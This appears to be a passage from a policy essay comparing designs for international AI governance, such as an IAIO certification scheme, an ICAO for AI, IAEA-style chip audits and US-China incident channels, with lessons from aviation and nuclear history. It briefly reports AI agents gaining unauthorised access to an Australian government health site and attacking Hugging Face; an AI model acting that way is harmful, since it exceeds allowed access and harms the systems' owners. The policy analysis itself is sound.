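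The case for wider access is stronger. The January 2026 change to EuroHPC's rules lets the EU own a share of the gigafactories' computing time and pass it on to startups, as Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) explains. A small company could then train a model without first giving a large cloud provider an ownership stake. This benefit doesn't require the partners to share model weights.

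Once countries share weights, theft becomes a serious problem. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels, on which level 3 should stop criminal gangs and higher levels are needed against a hostile state. He says that no AI company had reached even level 3 in 2024. If each of twelve countries kept a copy of the weights and had a 1% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 11% a year (1 − 0.99¹²). One central copy that people used over the internet would be safer, but the other members would have to trust the host not to cut them off.

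Strict security would also make the centre much less like CERN. Belfield describes windowless offices, bans on personal phones, and background checks on employees' finances and foreign relatives. Many researchers would rather work elsewhere, and those who stayed would find it harder to discuss their mistakes with outsiders.

Joint ownership might make power harder to abuse, because a government would struggle to plan abuses in secret with a dozen partners watching. But in the allied project, the partners' main protection would be the right to leave, and a country that left would lose access to the models. A member of MAGIC that disagreed with the others would have no other advanced developer to turn to.

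Joint projects are slow, too. If EuroHPC signs the gigafactory contracts in 2027 and the sites open within the 18 months allowed, the first may not start work until 2028, more than three years after the announcement. Choosing a site can also take a long time, and Llewellyn Smith has found that politics and money usually matter more than technical needs in the choice. He suggests attaching an AI organisation to an existing body so that it has administrative staff from the start. He adds that it could buy computing power much faster than anyone can build a particle accelerator.

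### A builder that judges its own work

A joint developer might also have to decide whether its own models were safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a useful test of how much this dual role matters. Since 1957, its statute has required it to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and, as far as it can, to make sure that its help does not serve military purposes. It gives countries technical assistance and has about 200 inspectors who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

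The two tasks support each other in one respect. In his chapter on the IAEA in Microsoft's collection, Trevor Findlay describes a bargain in which countries accept intrusive inspections partly because they get technology in return. The agency has also been willing to put control first. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 and cut back technical aid to the country the following year. Its worst failure, missing Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, had more to do with inspectors' limited access to undeclared sites than with any wish to promote nuclear power.

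The IAEA does not build reactors. The United States originally planned for the agency to collect nuclear material from the advanced countries and supply it to others, which would have meant checking on its own customers. That never happened, because countries started their own programmes and the United States and the Soviet Union supplied their partners directly. The agency's inspectors look for diversion to weapons, while each government remains responsible for deciding whether its reactors are safe enough to run.

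Countries that put promotion and safety regulation in the same government body have had more trouble. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it neglected safety. In Japan, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan moved safety regulation to a separate body.

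A joint AI developer would have an even stronger conflict of interest than those agencies, because it would be judging a product it had spent billions on. CFG's laboratory would earn money from licensing its technology, so it would lose income if it failed its own model. The partners could avoid this by leaving approval to another body, as Airbus does. Belfield suggests that a separate international agency could oversee the allied project. The laboratory could still invent tests and lend experts, as long as the outside agency chose which tests to use and decided whether to approve the model.

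Under MAGIC, that separation would be much harder to maintain. Inspectors would need to understand the most advanced models, and they could learn how to build one only at the institution they were inspecting.

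## Proposals for an international AI safety body

An international body could leave companies to build AI and deal only with how governments oversee them. The most detailed plan of this kind is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or models, an approach it calls jurisdictional certification. Members would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

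The plan borrows from ICAO, from the UN agency for shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which checks governments' controls on money laundering. It covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take much longer. Two of them worked for Microsoft, a company the rules would affect.

### Earning a certificate

The IAIO would first agree minimum standards with national regulators. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a country would have to license every model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, every company that trains such models, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would describe its training plans in advance, and the regulator would control the model's release. Data centres would account for the chips they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

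These figures are only examples. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, so a regulator using it today would have to license many ordinary models.

The IAIO's assessors would check that a country has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them, much as ICAO's auditors check aviation regulators. A small country without AI experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, and would then only have to impose the penalties. This might also make the country's certificate more convincing. When Hans Blix ran the IAEA, he compared its inspectors to a lift company's, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible.

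### A certified exporter, an uncertified one and a cheat

Suppose South Korea and Germany both belong to the IAIO, and a company in Seoul wants to sell German hospitals a program that reads chest X-rays. The company declares which AI models the program uses and where their developers trained them. German officials check those countries against the IAIO's list, and the sale can go ahead. They don't need to know how the Korean regulator examined the model, although the program still has to meet the rules for medical devices.

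A rival company in an uncertified country can't make the sale, even if it tests its models more carefully than the Korean company does. The rival can press its government to apply for a certificate, move its training to a certified country, or rebuild the program on a model from a certified country. If the Korean company used the rival's model for even one step, such as drafting the report for the doctor, Germany would have to refuse the Korean program too.

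Cheating is harder to deal with. A certified country might let a favoured developer train a large model without a licence. The IAIO could keep a register of advanced chips. If a country's data centres reported 20,000 fewer chips than manufacturers had sold them, the country would have to explain the difference. But the developer could spread the training over three sites of 900 chips, each too small to need a licence. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the three sites could reach 10²⁴ operations in about eleven days. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could measure total computing power instead of counting chips, and take account of the connections between sites.

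If the IAIO withdrew the cheat's certificate, the other members would have to stop buying its AI, and each might prefer to leave that to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a country could keep its own certificate only if its laws enforced the trade restrictions. A member that cared only about money would then cut off the cheat if

trade with the cheat < chance of losing its own certificate × trade with the other members

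For example, a member might do $20 billion of AI trade a year within the group, including $1 billion with the cheat. It would gain by enforcing the rule if failing to do so carried more than a 1/19 (about 5%) chance of losing its certificate.

### If the United States stays out

A member's incentives change if the country without a certificate is the United States. Suppose that $12 billion of the member's $20 billion in trade is with America. Cutting off that trade would cost $12 billion to protect $8 billion, so the member would do better to keep trading even if it were certain to lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the arrangement.

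They also think that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. One remedy would be to reserve IAIO board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. But a board seat would do little to persuade a country that objects to any outside assessment. If the United States declined to apply, members would have to give up most of the leading models or drop the rule.

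Access to chips would give the group only limited influence over China. Trager and colleagues think a certificate would probably be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, because governments also restrict these exports for other reasons. China would have little reason to let its regulators be assessed if the United States could still refuse it the chips.

A smaller group could start on its own, as Trager and colleagues suggest. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, for instance, could assess one another before restricting any trade. They would learn whether the assessments work, though at first a certificate would affect little besides a country's reputation.

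### What a border can stop

Customs officers can count chips, but they can't tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped write its brake software. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls will have to evolve. They point to forestry, where certified wood passes only between certified firms so that nobody can mix in other timber. A similar system for AI would depend largely on companies' declarations, and a programmer could easily leave out brief use of an uncertified chatbot.

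The rule would be more practical if it applied only to companies that sell access to a model. There are few of them, and they need to collect payments and rent computers, so a government could order banks and hosting firms to stop serving an uncertified company. The narrower rule would leave out goods designed with AI, but it would cover the most direct way for a dangerous model to reach users.

Neither version would do much to control open-weight models. A certified country could refuse to license the publication of a model's weights, but it couldn't recall weights that a developer in an uncertified country had already published. It could forbid its own companies to use them, but those companies could lose useful tools. In The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, says his company relied on a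 Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Under a strict import rule, that model might have been illegal to use.

### An ICAO for AI

Governments could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on safety rules without agreeing on trade, as they did for aviation in 1944. Regroup Playbook describes how delegates from more than fifty nations met in Chicago while the United States and Britain disagreed over trade. The Americans, who led the world in aircraft production, wanted their airlines to fly freely. The British feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

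The conference's subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, joked to reporters that "everybody is against bad weather". But countries never really settled the argument over landing rights, and have traded them in bilateral deals ever since.

Regroup Playbook proposes the same division for AI. All countries would negotiate technical safety rules together, and national regulators would apply them. Bilateral deals and smaller coalitions would handle export controls and access to computing power. China and the United States could then both belong to the safety body while still refusing each other chips.

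An early rule might require a developer whose AI agent breaks into a computer in another country to tell that country's government within a day, using agreed categories to describe the incident. Even governments that agree on little else could accept this rule, because any of them could be the victim.

Tests of dangerous capabilities would be much harder to agree on than standards for weather reports, because they could give a country a military advantage. An army could use a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid to judge how useful the model would be to it. An AI body modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would probably do best to start with reporting incidents, keeping records of evaluations and checking that evaluators are competent.

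Aviation also links safety and trade to some extent. ICAO can't punish a government that neglects safety, but the FAA can stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. If an ICAO for AI left market access to agreements among smaller groups of countries, enforcing its rules would depend on those agreements. For instance, a group of countries could refuse AI services from any country that failed an audit against the common standards. That arrangement would be very close to the IAIO.

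### Inspectors in the data centre

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Regroup Playbook argues that this is unlikely to work because nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for software, which anyone can copy and modify. The IAEA, by contrast, polices scarce physical materials and industrial plants.

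Belfield starts from the opposite observation, that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of equipment. Each sensitive good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The data centres are also large and expensive enough to be hard to hide.

These arguments concern different stages, training a model and running it. Inspectors could find a data centre that was training a new frontier model, but they could not find every copy of a finished one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Belfield accepts that even at the training stage, the plan would be much less compelling if developers learned to train frontier models on modest equipment or at many small sites.

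Belfield's agency would develop in five phases. Governments would run their first evaluations of frontier models, build up the network of AI safety institutes, agree safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance with them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. The first two phases are under way. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified, a penalty similar to the one Trager's group proposes.

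Belfield suggests tracking chips with unique identity numbers, a register and random audits. The audits would need only small samples. If a country had secretly moved 2,000 of the 100,000 chips registered at one site, inspectors who tried to locate 150 chips chosen at random from the register would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one missing. They would still not know what the remaining chips were computing. One proposal is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to reply in time.

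International inspectors could also learn companies' technological secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to discover such secrets, which is a large part of why the IAIO would leave inspections of the most advanced companies to their own governments. But a government that wants its national champion to win may not inspect it thoroughly.

### A body in Washington and one in Shanghai

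The heads of the American AI companies prefer institutions that the United States would lead. TechCentral reports that Sam Altman called in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum in July 2026, and that Demis Hassabis proposed his industry-funded standards body soon afterwards. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, which is conceivable because it would need no treaty. The body's eventual sanction would be exclusion from the American market.

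Most of Hassabis's board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, the US government and open-source developers. Other governments would have no seats, even though the board's decisions would affect which models reached their citizens. The tests would apply to open models as well as closed ones, but Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access, and released his latest model as open source. The United States could keep such a model off American cloud services, but a bank in Nairobi could still download it.

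China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested that city for the headquarters. As China described it then, the organisation would help countries coordinate their rules and technical standards, and help poorer countries use AI. The description included no inspectors or trade penalties.

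Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, list the organisation among China's contributions but recommend a framework centred on the United Nations. They argue that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made cooperation harder. An organisation that offers technology and training would probably attract countries that feel left out of the American plans. It would do less about a dangerous model, particularly one that China had released.

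If both bodies were created, a developer might have to pass two sets of tests, with neither side accepting the other's results. Businesses already complain of a similar problem on a smaller scale. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report warning that differing national AI standards are raising companies' costs.

### What the United Nations already has

Of the international bodies working on AI, the UN has the widest membership but the least power. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gathers evidence for governments but does not tell them what to do. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting open to every member state.

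The panel has been fairly quick to take up new evidence. In September 2026 it published a brief on AI agents that described the attack on Hugging Face. A country with no AI safety institute can use such a brief to work out what to ask a developer, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make the developer answer.

| Design | Members | What it would control | Enforcement | Open-weight models | First practical step |
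|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | Willing countries, perhaps a small group at first | Each government's oversight of AI | Import bans and refusal of chips | Members could refuse to license publication, but not stop foreign copies | Agree minimum standards and assess a few members |
| ICAO for AI | All countries | Technical safety rules | National regulators, with penalties only through smaller deals | Undecided | Common categories for reporting incidents |
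| US-led standards body | The US government, companies and independent experts | Individual frontier models | Exclusion from the US market | Same tests as closed models | Voluntary review before release |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and any country that joins | No products; it would coordinate rules and offer help | None proposed | No restriction proposed | Training and shared standards |
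| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members, with independent experts on the panel | Nothing; they provide evidence and a forum | None | Can study them | Already at work |
| IAEA-style agency | Countries that accept inspectors | Chips and large training runs | Inspections and refusal of chips | Could inspect the training, but not the copies | A chip register and trial audits |

### The Security Council session of 23 September

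AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Regroup Playbook lists a wide range of government proposals: global principles from Britain, a UN convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore, and compulsory testing and incident reporting from Germany and Singapore. More than thirty countries, led by Finland and Norway, backed a declaration that favoured building on existing UN mechanisms while exploring whether AI needs a new institution.

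France convened a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, during its month as the Council's president. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, but the Center on International Cooperation says this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website in June.

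*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked governments to test models to common standards, find better ways to evaluate them and verify the results, report serious incidents to one another, and agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* (Yeni Şafak) adds that he wanted the common tests to cover both misuse and loss of control. Altman spoke more generally about cooperation and said that accountable governments, not just laboratories in San Francisco, should shape the most important decisions.

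Governments could meet all of Amodei's requests without creating a body that licenses models. An AI equivalent of ICAO could write the testing standards and collect incident reports. Verification would be the hard part, since it requires access to companies or data centres that a foreign government would rather keep closed.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race. He said the race was a result of the companies' own choices.

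Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that AI would be a major focus of his country's G20 presidency in 2027 and that Britain would push for common global standards, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, and is small enough to negotiate in. But it can't pass laws, and because it works by consensus, any large member can block a substantial agreement.

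The United States seems likely to use that power. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that worries about control did not justify new global structures. He did accept international work to share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. The International Network's joint exercises fit that description well, and Britain might get further by proposing similar work than by proposing anything it called regulation.

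### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump has been more willing to talk about AI with China alone. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that he and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start a government dialogue on AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese academic Sun Chenghao suggested that the talks might go better if the two governments discussed chip exports separately. Regroup Playbook recommends a similar separation worldwide.

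After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said it would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both parts of the agreement but said only that it respected the American wording.

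The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. Since the United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, the White House might have nothing to pass on until a company voluntarily reported one.

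The threshold for reporting an incident matters just as much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would be a likely trigger for a report. If an American agent entered a Chinese website without authorisation but did no damage, Beijing would hear about it under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's. The broader threshold would give more warning but require each side to admit more often what its models can do.

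By 10 November, Bessent had said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the closest the American and Chinese governments have come to technical work together on frontier models, since China does not belong to the International Network. But sharing methods does not oblige either country to accept the other's results, and the most useful methods may be secret.

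Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024, covering only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. How much the new agreement changes depends on what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a list of fifty targets in a minute is involved, even if he hasn't read it. Neither country can easily check whether the other's officers read such lists before approving them.

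## When international safety regimes succeed and fail

Good relations between governments are a poor predictor of whether a shared safety regime will work. In 1985, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic controllers across the North Pacific. Canada and the United States have relied on each other's aviation regulators for decades, but in January 2026 Donald Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from every aircraft built in Canada.

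### Six conditions

Nicolaidis and Shaffer ask why countries accept each other's rules or checks in some industries but not in others that seem similar. They find that three things matter on the regulators' side. The two systems must be compatible enough for each country to tolerate the other's decisions. Regulators must be able to deliver what trade negotiators promise on their behalf. And the countries need a way to monitor each other afterwards, because each could gain by quietly lowering its standards once its products had access to the other's market.

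They wrote mainly about trade between friendly countries, so their list needs additions for AI. The history of aviation, medicines, nuclear power and weapons suggests six conditions for success: a shared interest in the result, regulators of similar competence, harm that people can measure and trace, market access that can be used as leverage, technical questions kept separate from commercial ones, and little military value in what is being regulated.

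The EU and the United States had no shared interest in the electrical safety part of their 1998 agreement. American manufacturers could already sell electrical goods in Europe without a laboratory's certificate, and American laboratories would only have gained competitors, so nobody in the United States pressed the regulator to make that part work. But telecommunications firms lobbied for their part of the agreement and went on to seek similar deals in Asia and Latin America.

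Rich countries seldom recognise poor countries' checks, partly because of differences in competence, but outsiders can reduce those differences. For example, the EU gave refrigerators and free advice to African countries in the Great Lakes region so that their fish could meet European standards.

Two Soviet accidents show why being able to trace harm matters. In April 1986, radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant, and Sweden worked out roughly where it had come from before Moscow announced anything. By September, countries including the United States and the Soviet Union had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. In 1979, anthrax had leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors. Soviet officials blamed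 contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

David Bach and Abraham Newman argued in 2007 that a large market gives a government leverage over foreign firms only if its regulators also have expertise and the legal power to shut those firms out. The FAA has all three, so foreign governments tend to hire more inspectors when it lowers their safety rating.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that agreements to limit a technology are hardest to reach when its military and civilian uses look alike and both are widespread. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also learn a great deal about the other side's army and industry.

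There are too few comparable regimes to test these conditions statistically, and most cases involve several of them at once.

### The bargain at Chicago

The conference that produced the Chicago Convention is the best example of keeping technical and commercial questions apart. Delegates from 54 nations met from 1 November to 7 December 1944 and, according to ICAO's account, considered four rival plans for running international aviation. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and operate the airlines on the main world routes, but a committee soon rejected this plan. Canada wanted an authority that would allocate routes, review fares and decide how often airlines could fly, all under fixed formulas. Britain wanted a similar authority with more discretion. The United States wanted an authority that would deal with technical matters and only give advice on everything else.

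The American, British and Canadian delegations negotiated in private from 12 to 20 November. They broadly agreed that the new body would not allocate routes or fix fares, but the conference then stalled over the "fifth freedom", an airline's right to pick up and drop passengers at stops along a route through several countries. On a flight from New York to Cairo through London, for example, an American airline might want to sell seats between London and Cairo, competing with a British one. Both governments accepted that this right needed a limit but couldn't agree on a formula.

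The conference worked around the deadlock by letting each country choose how much to sign. The American Historical Association's *How Free Are the Skyways?* (1945) explains that one agreement contained only two rights, to cross a country's airspace and to land there for purposes such as refuelling. Another added three more, including the rights to carry passengers to and from an airline's own country. By mid-1947, 36 countries had accepted the narrower agreement. The broader one never had more than 17 members, and the United States, which had suggested offering it, gave notice of withdrawal in July 1946. Countries instead negotiated routes in pairs, often using a standard form that the conference had drafted.

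Meanwhile, the conference had produced 188 pages of draft technical rules. Governments could agree on these because standards such as a common format for weather reports help every airline without affecting which one gets the passengers. Even a country without an airline gained, since foreign pilots would understand its controllers. Agreeing on safety alone left governments free to restrict flights and fares, which they did for decades. But if Britain and the United States had each refused to agree to the safety rules until it got its way on routes, there might have been no convention.

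### Military aircraft and the Soviet Union

The Chicago Convention also left out the most sensitive aircraft. Article 3 exempts "state aircraft", which include those in military, customs and police service. These aircraft need special permission to enter another country, and governments promise only to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when writing rules for their own state aircraft.

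This exemption depends on how a government uses an aircraft, not on the aircraft's technology. Boeing based its Stratocruiser airliner partly on the B-29 bomber, but the convention covered only the airliner. The line is harder to draw for AI, because the same model can check a bank's software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. Governments could still leave military use out of an AI agreement, but the results of civilian tests would still have military value.

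The Soviet Union recalled its delegation before the Chicago conference opened, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland. Until it joined the convention in 1970, it arranged flights with other countries through bilateral agreements. ICAO could manage without it because Soviet airliners carried only a small part of international traffic. An AI regime could also start without China, but the gap in its coverage would be much larger, since people in many countries already run Chinese open models.

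### Two registrations for one aircraft

Before 2022, Russian airlines leased many of their Boeing and Airbus jets from foreign owners, who had registered them in places such as Ireland and Bermuda. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU sanctions called for European companies to end those leases, according to Travel Weekly's *Russia loses spot on U.N. aviation group's governing council*. Russia let its airlines register the jets in Russia instead of returning them. HSToday puts the number at close to 500.

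Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot have valid registrations in two countries at once. The country of registration is responsible for the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, so regulators need to know which country that is. If Airbus finds a faulty part, for example, they need to know who will order the repair. AIN's *ICAO Calls on Russia to Cease Dual Aircraft Registration* (2022) reports that Russia let jets with dual registration operate even after their original registries had revoked their certificates. ICAO (2022) warned that dual registration raised doubts about whether an aircraft's certificate was valid internationally.

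ICAO's Council called on Russia to stop breaking international aviation rules, and later, in *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation*, asked all member states to condemn it. That autumn Russia lost its seat on the Council, where it had been one of eleven states "of chief importance in air transport". It tried to return in September 2025 but won 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to *Russia fails to reclaim ICAO council seat* on the news summary site Particle News.

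None of this stopped the jets from flying inside Russia. Western governments had few penalties left to threaten, because they had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war. When the FAA lowered Russia's safety rating in April 2022, those airlines had no American routes to lose. The rule still seems to have had some effect elsewhere. The Russian news outlet RBC reported that China, which had not joined the sanctions, was refusing entry to re-registered jets.

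The United States would have a similar problem enforcing AI rules on China, because it already restricts sales of advanced chips. It could still offer China chips as a reward for complying.

### A threat against Canadian aircraft

The American dispute with Canada was over four business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. On 29 January 2026 Trump announced on social media that he was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other Canadian-built aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff. The Straits Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* reported 5,425 Canadian-built aircraft in service on the American register, including regional jets that large airlines depend on. A White House official then said that Trump did not mean aircraft already in operation. Existing rules appear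 to let the FAA revoke a certificate only on safety grounds. Airline officials warned that if the United States could revoke certificates for economic reasons, other countries could too.

Trump had some reason to complain about the delay. Canada took almost six years to approve the smaller G500 and G600, according to Air & Cosmos' *Les Gulfstream G500 et G600 enfin certifiés… Par Transport Canada* (2026). The FAA approved Bombardier's Global 8000, a direct competitor of Gulfstream's G800, only about a month after Canada did. But John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, disputes the charge of protectionism in The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) and attributes the delays to Canada's rigorous certification process.

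Canada approved the Gulfstream G500 and G600 on 15 February. Five days later, The Canadian Press' *Feds certify Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets* (2026) reported possible de-icing concerns about the G700 and G800. Canada had approved those as well by 25 February, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Transport Canada validates Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 certifications* (2026).

The Canadian engineers may simply have finished their work. The FAA's head had said earlier that month that he expected some of the approvals soon, according to Ryan in *Transport Canada Validates Gulfstream G500, G600*. But other countries can't easily tell whether the president's threat hurried the engineers. When Canada reviewed the repaired 737 MAX separately from the FAA, other regulators could treat its approval as independent evidence. They have less reason to rely on an approval that comes a few weeks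 after a threat.

Trump repeated his accusation in August after trade talks collapsed, although Canada had approved all four jets by then. CBS News' *Bombardier caught in the crossfire of escalating U.S.-Canada trade feud* reported that in September he threatened to ban Bombardier's sales in the United States as Canada's retaliatory tariffs took effect. He backed down on 19 October in Wichita, Kansas, where Bombardier employs 1,500 people. The Canadian Press' *‘We’re not hurting them’* (2026) noted that both parties were fighting for Kansas in the coming midterm elections.

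Certification probably survived the dispute because American rules tied it to safety and because American workers and airlines would have suffered. The separation agreed at Chicago depends on protections like these in each country, and AI has very few. The United States did not have to cite any published safety standard when it put two of Anthropic's models under export controls in June.

### How AI scores in 2026

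How well AI meets the conditions depends on which countries are trying to cooperate. These ratings are rough judgements, and the groups overlap. Kenya and Australia, for example, belong to the International Network but mostly use frontier models from other countries.

| Condition | Allied AI safety institutes | United States and China | Countries that use frontier models but do not make them |
|---|---|---|---|
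| Shared interest in the result | Mostly met: all want reliable tests | Partly met: both want warning of incidents, but both want to lead | Mostly met: they share the risks and have no developer to protect |
| Similar competence | Partly met: a few institutes do most of the technical work | Possibly met, but hard to confirm | Not met: many have no testers |
| Harm that people can measure and trace | Partly met: shared methods, but disputed meaning | Barely met: no agreed threshold for reporting | Barely met: they depend on developers' records |
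| Leverage through market access | Partly met: the EU has legal powers, but much testing is voluntary | Barely met: chip controls are already in use | Barely met alone, better in a group |
| Technical questions apart from commercial ones | Partly met: the Network avoids approvals | Barely met: chips and safety are entangled | Partly met: supply depends on foreign trade policy |
| Little military value | Not met | Not met | Partly met: fewer have military models to protect |

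The allied institutes come closest. Through joint exercises, they have explained some of the differences in their scores, and they can check each other's work on open models. Unreleased models and classified tests are harder to share.

The United States and China have made a start by planning an incident channel, but neither country has observed the other's testing. The chips that China wants are also the most obvious means of enforcing an agreement, so negotiators will struggle to keep trade out of safety talks.

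A country that uses frontier models but doesn't build them has in effect already accepted foreign rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this mutual recognition by default, because a government that lets in a product usually also accepts the rules under which it was made. They ask how Britain could practically stop its citizens from watching foreign satellite television, and a government today would have at least as much trouble keeping out a model that people can download. These countries also have little say in the rules. One Giant Leap's *How AI regulation is following the flightpath of aviation* cites a count by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, in which 118 countries belonged to none of seven major initiatives on governing AI. They would have more influence if they acted together. Developers would find it harder to ignore fifty small countries asking for the same incident report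 than one, and they would have only one form to fill in.

All three groups have trouble tracing harm. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and an investigation could take much longer if a developer denied that an agent was its own.

### Rivals who shared safety rules

A pessimist could say that AI fails the conditions between the United States and China, where an agreement matters most, and that each failure makes the others worse. Because models have military value, both governments have reason to keep their best tests secret. Neither can judge the other's competence without seeing those tests, so neither has much reason to trust the other's results. Safety and commerce are also hard to separate, since limiting dangerous capabilities can also limit what companies sell. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found the problems too varied and the geopolitics too complicated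 for any one global body to handle.

Mistakes may also be hard to undo. Nicolaidis and Shaffer think that regulators are more willing to accept mutual recognition if they can later withdraw from it. But withdrawing recognition would not help once an open model had been released.

Even hostile states have agreed on shared safety rules when accidents threatened them both. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. The following May, ICAO's members unanimously adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A year later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to link their air traffic controllers across the North Pacific.

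Rivals have even agreed on rules for their armed forces. After dangerous encounters that included a 1967 collision between an American destroyer and Soviet warships, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their ships would signal their intentions and would not simulate attacks on each other. The agreement did not require either navy to reveal how its weapons worked.

However, these agreements covered only warnings and conduct, and none let one side test what the other's weapons could do. The Soviet Union also hid the Korean airliner's flight recorders, which Russia released about a decade later. And both governments could easily picture the next disaster, whereas no deaths have been reported from the AI break-ins of 2026.

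The United States and China probably will not soon accept each other's tests of dangerous capabilities. Shared warnings about incidents look much more achievable, as do simple rules of conduct, such as a promise not to test hacking agents on computers with an open internet connection.

### What governments can create, and what they must wait for

Governments can do most about competence. Before the 1998 agreement, European officials doubted that the United States could vouch for its testing laboratories, because it had no coordinated system for accrediting them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology responded with a programme to oversee the organisations that test and certify products. The richer members of the International Network could similarly train testers in countries with few.

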